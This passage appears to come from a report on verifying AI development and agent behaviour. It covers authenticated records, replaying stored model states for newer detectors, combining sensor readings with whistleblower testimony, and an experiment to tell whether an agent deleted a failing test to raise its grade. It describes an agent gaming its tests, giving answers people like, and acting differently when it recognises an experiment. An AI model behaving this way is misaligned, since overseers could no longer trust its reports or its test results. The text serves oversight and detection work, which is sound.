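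A third benefit is that nobody can alter the record unnoticed if someone outside the operator's control keeps a copy. This matters because detection methods improve, and old records can then be checked again. Anyone who recorded 561 as a prime after a Fermat test can recheck it with the better test. Similarly, an overseer who has kept an agent's inputs, outputs and exact weights can recompute its internal states and apply a detector that didn't exist at the time. Jiang and colleagues replayed stored work in this way to see how early their detector could recognise a shortcut.

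The overseer would need to authenticate the internal states too. Otherwise, the Prover could run one model for its customers and submit the internal states of a better-behaved one. Attestation or an exact re-run could show that the states came from the model that served the customers.

### What people can add

A signature cannot add information that the sensor did not capture. In the earlier example, the power curve left the permitted explanation 20 times as likely as the forbidden one. Suppose an engineer then reports that the run was for the forbidden model, and that such a report is ten times as likely if it is true as if it is false. The report reduces the odds in favour of the permitted explanation from 20:1 to 2:1, a change that even a perfect power meter could not have produced.

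| Source | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated readings | When and where something happened, and how much | Several purposes may fit |
| Inspection of data and code | Whether a declared job follows the rules | The Prover may withhold or disguise material |
| Interviews | What a job was for and who requested it | People may lie or not know |
| Whistleblowers | Plans that are missing from the official records | They may be mistaken, or nobody may come forward |

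Readings and testimony are most useful together. If a whistleblower describes a secret training run in one hall on a particular weekend, the Verifier can check whether the signed readings from that hall show enough activity for such a run. Inspectors can also use an unexplained peak in the readings to choose which job to examine, then question the engineers separately about it. Without the readings, an interview might produce only a general assurance that the company followed the rules.

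Human testimony is less useful when an AI agent planned the work itself, because there may be no employee who knows why it acted as it did. The overseer can ask the agent, but it may have learned to give answers that people like. An overseer with an authentic copy of the agent and its inputs can also repeat the task under different conditions.

For example, the overseer could take the agent that deleted a failing test and run it 100 times with the original grading and 100 times with grading that ignores the deletion. Before the second set, the overseer would tell the agent that deleting the test won't affect its grade. If the agent deletes the test in 60 runs of the first set and five of the second, it was probably trying to improve its grade. If the two numbers are similar, it becomes more plausible that the agent deleted the test because it was outdated. However, an agent that recognises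 the experiment could behave differently from how it did at work.
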